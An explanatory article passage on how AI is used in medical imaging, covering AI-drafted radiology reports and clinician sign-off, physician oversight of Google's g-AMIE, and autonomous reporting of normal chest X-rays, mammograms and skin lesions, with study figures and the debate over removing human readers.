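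Retrospective studies tend to miss this problem. They run the AI on old mammograms and compare its readings with the original human ones, often without any arbitration. Some simulate the arbitration, but a simulation can't fully predict how people will react to the AI's opinion. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* therefore had radiologists do the arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI was still non-inferior in both sensitivity and specificity, so the losses were not large enough to rule out the arrangement. The readers were still lukewarm about the software. Of the 21 who answered the survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, one step above not at all, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications, the small white specks that are often harmless.

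Some of this loss has nothing to do with AI. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019. In 26.1% of them, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screen and referred it to a consensus conference, which usually discusses only about 10% of all cases. About half of these women had further tests, which found no cancer, and the conference cleared the rest without testing.

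## A clinician signs a report or plan that AI has drafted

Generative AI can write the whole report, whereas the breast-screening software supplies scores and marks. The radiologist then starts with a finished description of the image, so her task changes from making her own interpretation to checking the AI's.

False findings in a draft are much easier to catch than omissions. If the draft mentions a fracture that isn't there, she can look at that bone and delete the sentence, but nothing in the text prompts her to look for something the draft omits. For the 58-year-old man with the cough, a draft might read "Lungs clear, heart size normal", which is an ordinary report. To find the tumour behind his heart, she would have to search the image as thoroughly as if she had no draft.

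This arrangement has a human in the loop, since a clinician must sign every draft.

### From image to signature

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI drafting worked at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. After staff take an X-ray, a server sends the AI model the image, the reason for the examination and an earlier image for comparison. The model writes a draft report in a median of three seconds. The radiologist can open the draft as a template in her usual reporting software, compare it with the image, edit it and sign it. Other doctors then act on the signed report.

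Some hospitals could add a second check. In the prospective study in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited the AI drafts, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. The juniors' reports had an average quality score of 4.36 with the drafts and 4.12 without them.

### How good the drafts are

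Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published one of the larger tests in September 2025. Seven chest radiologists judged whether reports written by KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports, were acceptable. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient images. The comparison with radiologists' reports left out the intensive care patients.

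| | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as written or with minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable as written | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities that need referral | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), but the other three are statistically significant. The first row also somewhat favors the radiologists, because it compares their finished reports with drafts that nobody had checked. Even so, most of the radiologists surveyed thought the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

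The sensitivity and specificity figures give an idea of the checker's workload. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 X-rays show an abnormality that needs referral. The drafts would identify 162 of them and raise 152 false alarms, while the radiologists' reports would identify 119 and raise 51. To correct every draft, a radiologist would have to reject the 152 false alarms and find the 38 abnormalities that the drafts missed. Finding those 38 is harder, and on these figures she would often have missed them without AI too.

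Products also differ widely. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from five models with radiologists' reports on 478 emergency patients who had a CT scan on the same day as their chest X-ray. Three chest radiologists rated every report without knowing its source. In the table, a serious miss is one that the rater considered both unacceptable and clinically significant. A hallucination is a statement that the image could not support, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never had.

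| Source of report | Acceptable as written or with minor revision | Serious miss | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 74.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 84.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 71.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 63.7% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 41.1% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

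Lingshu's reports were among the clearest but had by far the most serious misses, including all nine collapsed lungs in the study. A clinician who judges a draft by how well it reads would trust Lingshu's reports too much.

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but the result should be read with some caution. Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, is among the paper's affiliations. The radiologists' reports were very short, with a median of five words. Trainees wrote most of the earlier ones, and specialists wrote the later ones while covering for striking trainees. Raters found only 74.3% of the radiologists' reports acceptable, compared with 89.2% in the study by Hwang and colleagues. An acceptability rate therefore depends heavily on the patients and the raters, and means little outside its own study.

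### Time saved and errors left in live use

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they had the model. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be between 8 and 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the same period.

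Laboratory results show larger gains. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists cut their reading time by 42% with AI drafts, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The Northwestern figure is a better guide to what a hospital might gain, because it comes from routine patient care.

To check for errors, the researchers counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to signed reports, and found 17 with the model and 16 before it was introduced. They also had radiologists review 800 of the reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

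Both results are evidence against large harms, but neither rules out small ones. An addendum requires someone to notice the error, and a missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year. The peer review covered 400 reports of each kind, so if drafts had raised the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, there would have been about four extra errors, too few to detect reliably. The study was also not randomised. The draft was an optional template, so radiologists may have used it more often for simpler images.

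The drafts contained errors that mattered. In a silent trial on 97,651 X-rays, the researchers used software to search the draft text for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Radiologists had found 33 and alerted the clinical team, and the software flagged 24 of them. In the nine it missed, the drafts generally reported no significant collapse. These were not easy cases, since radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but a clinician who signed the drafts without checking them would have sent out false all-clears.

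### g-AMIE: AI interviews the patient and a physician signs the plan

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and drafts a diagnosis and plan for a physician to review later.

During the interview, g-AMIE may not give the patient individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that person. A second AI program screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times. When g-AMIE has enough information, it summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes and explains that a physician will see the transcript. It then writes a message to the patient and a note containing the patient's account, any objective findings, an assessment and a plan. The overseeing physician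 reads the note and message alongside the transcript, can edit both, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

To test this, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing which of the three had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

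| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
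| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, covering 64.2% of them against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Overseeing it took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study.

In the g-AMIE study, shown in the last row of the table, the overseers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in the rest. The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added urgent tests or referrals. But independent physicians saw no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing, and in most cases they thought the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that overseers and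 raters may have had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the billing office. That could explain some of the result, but the study still gives little evidence that the physician's review made the plans better.

The study is also weak evidence that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. The human interviewers worked by text, without training for the task, and under rules unfamiliar to physicians, who normally give advice as they go. No group of physicians consulted in their usual way. The patients were actors following a script with a known answer, and they couldn't deteriorate while waiting for a signature. The overseers could not contact a patient with a quick question, and although the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, no real patient depended on them.

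Another difference from radiology would remain even in a trial with real patients. A radiologist who doubts a draft can check it against the whole image, whereas the overseer of g-AMIE has only the answers to the questions the AI asked. If it never asked about weight loss, she can notice the gap and request a follow-up, but she cannot find the answer in the transcript.

### Speed, responsibility and the signature

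Supporters of drafting point out that senior radiologists already edit and sign trainees' reports, and physicians co-sign orders that nurse practitioners propose. A draft saves typing and dictation, a licensed clinician remains responsible for the answer, and the patient gets it sooner. Outpatients in the United States waited more than twice as long for an imaging report in 2023 as in 2014, according to a study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

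The objection is that a signature records who takes responsibility for the report, which matters for liability, but doesn't necessarily show that anyone checked it. A busy radiologist can glance at a plausible draft and sign it, and the result looks the same as a report she checked carefully.

The patient loses nothing if an AI draft saves the clinician time on dictation, but time saved by looking less at the images reduces the review that was supposed to justify the use of AI drafts. Huang and colleagues report a single documentation time per examination, which does not separate dictation from looking at the images.

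A small study suggests that thorough checking can take up most of the time an AI draft saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8.3% of the content but did not feel they had saved much time, because they still had to verify everything. Radiology may well be different, since a radiologist has to look at the image anyway and the draft mainly replaces dictation.

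Better drafts could make checking quicker. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that each statement in a draft should show its source, such as a measurement, an earlier report or the output of an AI model, and that the software should flag unsupported claims before anyone signs. This would help with false statements but would do much less for omissions, because a missing statement has no source to show.

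### Telling checking from signing

Hospitals could use several kinds of record to find out whether clinicians really review drafts.

Edit rates are the easiest measure to collect. At Northwestern, edits to a typical chest report amounted to 31% of the draft's word count, compared with 63% for other body parts, so radiologists were not signing every draft unchanged. An edit shows that the radiologist read the text, but it may only change the style, and it doesn't show that she examined the image. A low edit rate may also mean that the drafts were good. It would be more informative to count only edits that add or remove a finding, and to compare clinicians who receive similar cases. If most radiologists change a finding in one draft out of ten and a colleague never does, the difference should be investigated.

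Viewing times can reveal the worst cases, in which a clinician signs a report without reading it. MedGemma's reports in the study by Lim and colleagues had a median of 275 words, so anyone who signed one after ten seconds had not read it. A long viewing time is very weak evidence of careful review, since the radiologist may have been on the phone while the image was open.

Trends in these records are also hard to interpret. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which reading times fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds while the acceptability of AI reports rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) presents the growing acceptance as a promising sign. The figures would be the same whether the radiologists had learned where the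 drafts tend to go wrong or had become less critical.

A hospital could test clinicians' checking directly by deleting a real finding from an occasional draft, or inserting a false one, and counting how often the clinician corrects it. The software would have to intercept any uncorrected report before it reached the patient's doctor. Clinicians who know about the test may become more careful, which is good for patients but makes the result less typical of their usual checking. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's own, because an absurd sentence is easier to catch than a missing 9 mm nodule. Each clinician would see few planted errors, so the estimate would be imprecise. A radiologist who caught 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

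*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites studies in which researchers inserted errors into radiology reports, but those studies tested whether language models could detect the errors, not whether clinicians caught them in live work. Trials that gave clinicians erroneous advice from language models come closer to testing this, but they did not use the reports clinicians sign every day.

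A hospital could also have a second radiologist read a sample of images without seeing the draft, then compare her report with the signed one. That comparison would reveal omissions that edit rates and viewing times can't. But it requires a full extra reading of each sampled image, and the second radiologist can miss things too.

### Regulatory status

According to Imaging Technology News, the medical-imaging company Aidoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a developer closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority review when it applies for marketing authorisation. Aidoc would still need that authorisation before it could sell First Read for this use in the United States.

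Other drafting systems described here were research projects or tools built by hospitals. Northwestern developed its own model and studied it under a research protocol, and Radiology Business describes the version of KARA-CXR used in the experiment as strictly for research. A hospital considering a drafting product in late 2026 should therefore ask to see the authorisation and check that it covers written reports, because permission to move urgent X-rays up a worklist does not include permission to draft reports.

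## AI reports clearly normal cases and clinicians read the rest

Radiologists who edit AI drafts or read images alongside a risk score still open every examination. A hospital can save more of their time by letting the AI report clearly normal examinations without a clinician, so that clinicians read only the rest. This is the on-the-loop model if supervisors monitor the system. By autumn 2026, companies held European certificates to sell such software for chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin lesions.

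### The case for unread normals

Most of the work in screening goes into healthy people. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, the company whose viewer radiologists used in the PRAIM study. If software could identify many of the normal ones with very few mistakes, radiologists could spend their time on images where careful reading might change the result.

When images are left for clinicians to read, the reading is sometimes late or hurried. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A tumour on one of those images goes unreported for at least a month, partly because normal X-rays are ahead of it in the queue. If AI reported the normal ones, some patients would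 have a finding missed and others would be diagnosed earlier. The published studies mostly measure missed findings, so they leave out much of the benefit supporters expect.

Laboratories accepted a similar division of work long before modern AI. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scanned cervical smears and could set aside up to a quarter of the slides as needing no human review. Laboratory staff examined the rest.

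Letting AI report normal cases cuts clinicians' reading time by less than it cuts their caseload, because normal images are quick to read. At the median reading times in PRAIM, removing the 59% of examinations that the AI tagged normal would save only about 40% of the reading time.

### ChestLink and the first Danish study

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first autonomous image-reading system to earn the European CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the EU. It checks a chest X-ray for 75 abnormalities, reports it as normal if it finds none, and otherwise sends it to a radiologist, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

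Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were normal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

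The comparison favors the software more than it appears to, because the researchers classified the radiologists' reports from their text, and a working radiologist may well see a harmless old scar and leave it out. Such omissions are less likely to explain the result for critical findings, but ChestLink achieved that result by flagging more than nine in ten X-rays. Only 429 of the X-rays were normal, and ChestLink released 120 of them, which is 28.0% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of all X-rays. This is a modest benefit for a radiology department. Radiologists would have left 130 X-rays unread, including ten abnormal ones that the AI also called normal.

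The share of X-rays that AI can report alone depends heavily on which patients are X-rayed. These patients were mostly old and ill, with a median age of 69. Among the outpatients, the AI could have reported 11.6% of X-rays alone, according to Radiology Today. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of 522 X-rays requested by British family doctors and outpatient clinics were normal, so an AI would have far more to release there. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care. About half of those X-rays were normal, so ChestLink could have released roughly 18% of the total.

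### What a looser operating point costs

If a hospital raises the operating point, more images fall below it and are reported without a clinician reading them. Most of the additional images will be normal, but some will show disease that the AI scored as only slightly suspicious. The hospital would need better software to release more images without missing more disease.

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's group measured the trade-off with a different commercial tool in 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists classified 1,231 of the X-rays as "remarkable" and 730 as "unremarkable", which could include minor findings from a predefined list. The percentages in the first two rows come from RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, and the other figures are calculated.

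| | Strictest threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Unremarkable X-rays released | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 385 of 730 (52.7%) |
| Remarkable X-rays released by mistake | about 1 of 1,231 | about 25 of 1,231 |
| Mistakes as a share of the unread pile | about 0.6% | about 6% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 98.0% means it reports about 206 more normal X-rays without a clinician reading them. It also means about 24 more abnormal X-rays are reported as normal, or roughly one for every nine normal ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what conditions the 24 patients have.

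A chest radiologist graded every miss by the AI and the original reports as critical, clinically significant or insignificant, without knowing which had made it. The AI had fewer critical misses, but its misses were more severe on average. This can happen if radiologists overlook or leave out many minor findings, which lowers the average severity of their misses. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists, unlike the AI, interpret an image in light of the patient's condition. One of the AI's misses was in a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan. The AI classified her X-ray as normal at the loosest threshold and abnormal at the two stricter ones. Plesner concluded that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it reports normal X-rays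 alone, and that hospitals need a prospective test before they adopt it widely.

The share of X-rays released is a poor way to compare products. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 studies in which that share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The highest figure comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, in which the AI missed a third of the abnormal images (1,011 of 3,033). Its negative predictive value was still 99.9% because abnormal images were rare.

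Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. The larger of the two is Vasilev's own, on 575,549 X-rays from the general population. They report no false alarms for the AI in that study and count 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although they put the usual rate in preventive imaging at 1% to 20%. They probably counted every X-ray that the AI left for clinicians as truly abnormal, which would make the absence of false alarms an artefact of the counting.

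### The NHS silent trial

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of a commercial product, Annalise CXR. Over 12 months, the product analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, so its output did not affect anyone's care. It classified 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

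The negative predictive value was 94%, so the radiologists' reports appeared to contradict the AI on about 6% of the X-rays it called normal, or some 750. The researchers excluded 412 of these because the software that sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal had labelled them wrongly. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged that the AI had missed something clinically significant in 31, mostly subtle lesions or lesions overlapped by other structures.

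Storey and colleagues report 31 significant misses among 63,083 X-rays, a rate of 0.05%. If a hospital used the AI to release normal reports, radiologists would still read the 50,661 X-rays that it called abnormal. All 31 misses were among the other 12,422, which would go unread. The risk of a significant miss for a patient whose normal report came from the AI is therefore 0.25%, or one in 400. Across the five sites, there would be about one significant miss every 12 days.

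Even one in 400 is a minimum, because the experts reviewed only the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. If both missed a tumour, the case counted as an agreement. The first Danish study suggests that this happens, since routine reports there had missed 6.5% of the critical X-rays. But patients whose tumours are missed by both would get a false all-clear under the present system too, so the 31 are a fair estimate of the additional harm from no longer reading these X-rays, though not of all the disease in them.

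Both the AI and the radiologist called 18.5% of the X-rays normal. Storey and colleagues also suggest a more cautious option than autonomous reporting, in which hospitals could "deprioritize" nearly a fifth of examinations. A radiologist would still read them, but later, so the 31 patients' reports would be delayed rather than wrong.

### Chest X-ray readers after the normals leave

Nash and colleagues, who favour autonomous reporting once safeguards and the law are in place, worry about its effect on radiologists. The remaining images would be harder on average, which could cause more fatigue and more errors. Radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become worse at judging the limits of normal, and trainees need normal images to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, or returning some of the images the AI has classed as normal to the worklist.

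At the operating point in the NHS trial, this worry looks overstated. Only 57% of the X-rays that the AI flagged were abnormal according to the reports, so radiologists would still have had about 21,800 normal ones to read that year. The problem would grow as the software improved, because if it reported nearly all the normal X-rays, radiologists would read almost only abnormal ones.

"Normal" also needs a definition that doctors outside radiology share. An enlarged heart may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with known heart failure but an important finding in a 30-year-old. Nash and colleagues want a professional or regulatory consensus on what counts as normal before any hospital starts autonomous reporting, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they trained on. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.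 A radiologist who reads the request can point that out in the report, but software that analyses only the image lacks the information to do so.

Hospitals are moving slowly toward autonomous reporting. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust has begun by having ChestLink write preliminary reports on normal X-rays for radiologists to check. Its implementation leader, Line Tveiten, told Oxipit that the goal is to use the software without radiologist review. Nash and colleagues say UK law still requires a human to sign the report.

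### Vara's certificate for mammography

On 2 September 2026 Vara (2026) announced a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage, the first for any breast-screening AI. When the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report it as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations. The certificate covers only organised population screening, so it does not apply to a woman who sees a doctor about a lump, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

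The phrase "at least one" permits a second change. A programme that now has two readers for every examination could remove both from the clearly normal ones and one from the rest. If it made both changes at once and then missed more cancers, it would have trouble telling which change was the cause.

The certificate doesn't require screening programmes to use the software. Vara says any rollout depends on national guidelines and each country's clinical readiness, and it doesn't expect programmes to switch straight away. In its announcements, Vara doesn't name any programme that has adopted the new mode, or give the operating point, the share of examinations the certified system would release, or the number of cancers it would be likely to miss. A programme would need those last three details to decide whether to use the system.

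Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence, along with seven years of monitoring its software in use. But human readers read every examination in PRAIM, and its researchers only simulated leaving the ones tagged normal unread. Radiologists found few cancers among those examinations, or among the ones with low scores in MASAI. This is encouraging, but the counts exclude any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

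A direct test would assign some women to have clearly normal examinations reported by AI alone, then compare interval cancers between the groups. It would have to be very large, because even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI could not rule out an 18% rise in interval cancers. Vara argues that the certificate makes such research easier because guideline writers now have a product to consider. That seems right, but it also means that the certificate came before the evidence a cautious programme would want.

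### DERM and skin lesions

British dermatology, which is not subject to the radiation rules that govern X-ray reporting, has gone further. DERM, software made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in patients whose family doctor has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies the lesion by type, choosing the more serious type if it detects features of two. If it classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on what to watch for. If it flags the lesion as possibly cancerous or precancerous, a dermatologist reviews the photographs.

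DERM holds a Class III CE mark, the class for the highest-risk devices. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, recommended using DERM for three years in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence. NICE requires a health professional to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, because the studies include so few of these patients. Its committee had at first recommended only research. An appeal panel later decided that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early assessments.

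NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to obtain patients' consent, have a clinician give each result a second reading at first, and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the service runs. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway. By May 2025, some NHS organisations were discharging patients with benign lesions on DERM's result alone, according to Health Tech Digital (2025). Unlike patients whose chest X-rays no clinician reads, these patients can see the lesion and come back if it changes.

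Two studies in NICE's *Committee discussion* compare DERM on its own with dermatologists.

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer, against dermatologists who saw photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity in the same study | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Sensitivity for cancer, against dermatologists who saw the patient | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Specificity in the same study | 45.0% | 77.4% |

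The differences in sensitivity are within the margin of error, although neither study was designed to prove that the two are equivalent. The last row shows a weakness, since DERM would refer many patients whom a dermatologist would reassure in person. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are also unsuitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

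*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent assessment for the NHS by Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, pooled data supplied by the company and estimated a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. Some trial data suggested that autonomous use would discharge about half of patients and send around 1% of people home with a malignant lesion. If that means 1% of everyone assessed, it is about 2% of those discharged, for the same reason that 0.05% became 0.25% in the NHS chest X-ray trial. Most of these cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread.

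The company's own figures are better. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all of Skin Analytics, reports a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers, from 90,236 lesions with a known outcome. Only 1,889 of the lesions were melanomas, so the melanoma figure is only two percentage points above the 97.9% that calling every lesion harmless would have scored. The figure for all skin cancers means that about one in 200 of the lesions DERM called benign was a cancer. A dermatologist gave every lesion in the study a second reading, so these results again come from patients whom a clinician checked.

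#### What the second reading adds

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. The department had a dermatologist check every discharge that the AI proposed. Dermatologists reviewed 311 results, excluding lesions whose photographs the AI could not analyse. They agreed to discharge 231 and called the other 80 patients in. Of these, 35 had biopsies, and four had a cancer that DERM had called benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to drop the human check.

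In their data, second reading also led to 20 appointments for each cancer found. According to NICE, second readers at two other NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. NICE's reviewers estimated that a second reading might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so this would mean missing about one cancer per 1,000 patients instead of three.

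Follow-up of discharged patients is the best evidence on whether those misses matter, but there is little of it. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that no lesion DERM had discharged at two hospitals had come back as a cancer during the study. This is reassuring about fast-growing tumours, but it can't rule out slow-growing ones or cancers in patients who went elsewhere.

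Walton and colleagues found very substantial resistance, especially among clinicians, to using DERM without a dermatologist's assessment. The 18 health professionals whose interviews NICE considered were more open to this. They liked having a second reader but would accept going without one if the data came to support it.

### How far Jha and Gefter disagree

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports an informal poll on a 2025 RSNA debate about whether AI is ready for "totally autonomous" interpretation of chest X-rays. Warren Gefter argued against autonomous reading, and 68.4% of respondents sided with him over Saurabh Jha. Totally autonomous interpretation goes well beyond having AI release only normal X-rays.

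If the X-ray is only a data point, as Jha holds, reporting it doesn't require radiology training, and radiologists can move to quality control. He expects their work to change but not to decrease.

Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. He cited AI-written reports that describe a hip implant on a chest X-ray or compare the image with an earlier one that did not exist. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist whom the organisers asked to judge, shared this concern and estimated that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain an unsupported statement. These problems arise in software that writes free text and count for much less against a tool like ChestLink, which either issues a standard normal report or passes the image on. Its typical error is to leave out a finding.

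The two speakers held similar views on releasing normal cases. Gefter accepts AI for that task, and Carey reports Gefter's proposal that AI should read the cases it can classify with certainty and pass the rest to a radiologist. This is close to what the Danish and British researchers tested. Gefter's remaining objection was that autonomous AI would need continuous, real-time detection of drift (a fall in performance after deployment), which he said did not exist. Vara now says it has built such detection for mammography.

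### The New York proposal

The argument became much angrier in the spring of 2026. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March he told a panel that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. AI would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer".

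The plan resembles Vara's, but it appears to let the AI report far more examinations alone, because under Vara's certificate a radiologist still reads the doubtful ones. If radiologists see only the examinations the AI calls abnormal, the number that go unread depends on the AI's threshold, which the report of Katz's remarks does not give. At an ordinary screening threshold, the AI would flag a few women in a hundred, and nobody would read the other women's images.

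David Lubarsky, who heads a neighbouring hospital network, told the panel that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from the AI his hospitals use is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business cites no study for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with the trials. In MASAI, where radiologists read every image with AI support, doctors later diagnosed interval cancers in about 15 of every 10,000 women. A shorter follow-up or women at lower risk could explain some of the gap. More probably, Lubarsky's figure includes only errors that were found soon after the test.

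Radiologists objected at once. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The president of the doctors' union at Katz's hospitals wrote in *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz* (Quee, 2026) that the union was "deeply disappointed". It wants technology to strengthen doctors' judgment without replacing it. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Nicholas Galante predicts that AI will give radiologists more time for hard cases and for talking to patients, a benefit that supporters of AI-only reporting of normal cases also promise.

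Suhail is almost certainly right that some patients would be harmed, since every study of leaving scans unread when AI calls them normal has found some missed disease. But radiologists also miss disease, so his prediction doesn't show that more patients would be harmed overall. Hospitals could test that by running the AI silently at Katz's proposed operating point and following the women it would have cleared. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School raised an objection that this test would not answer. He told Hall that planes can fly themselves, but he would still choose one with two pilots, even if he knew the data.

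## AI gives both normal and abnormal results without a clinician

In a few narrow tasks, AI issues both normal and abnormal results by itself, instead of leaving every doubtful or abnormal case to a clinician. The best-known example is eye screening for people with diabetes. A patient can learn during a visit to her family doctor that she needs to see an eye specialist, although no clinician has interpreted the photographs of her eyes.

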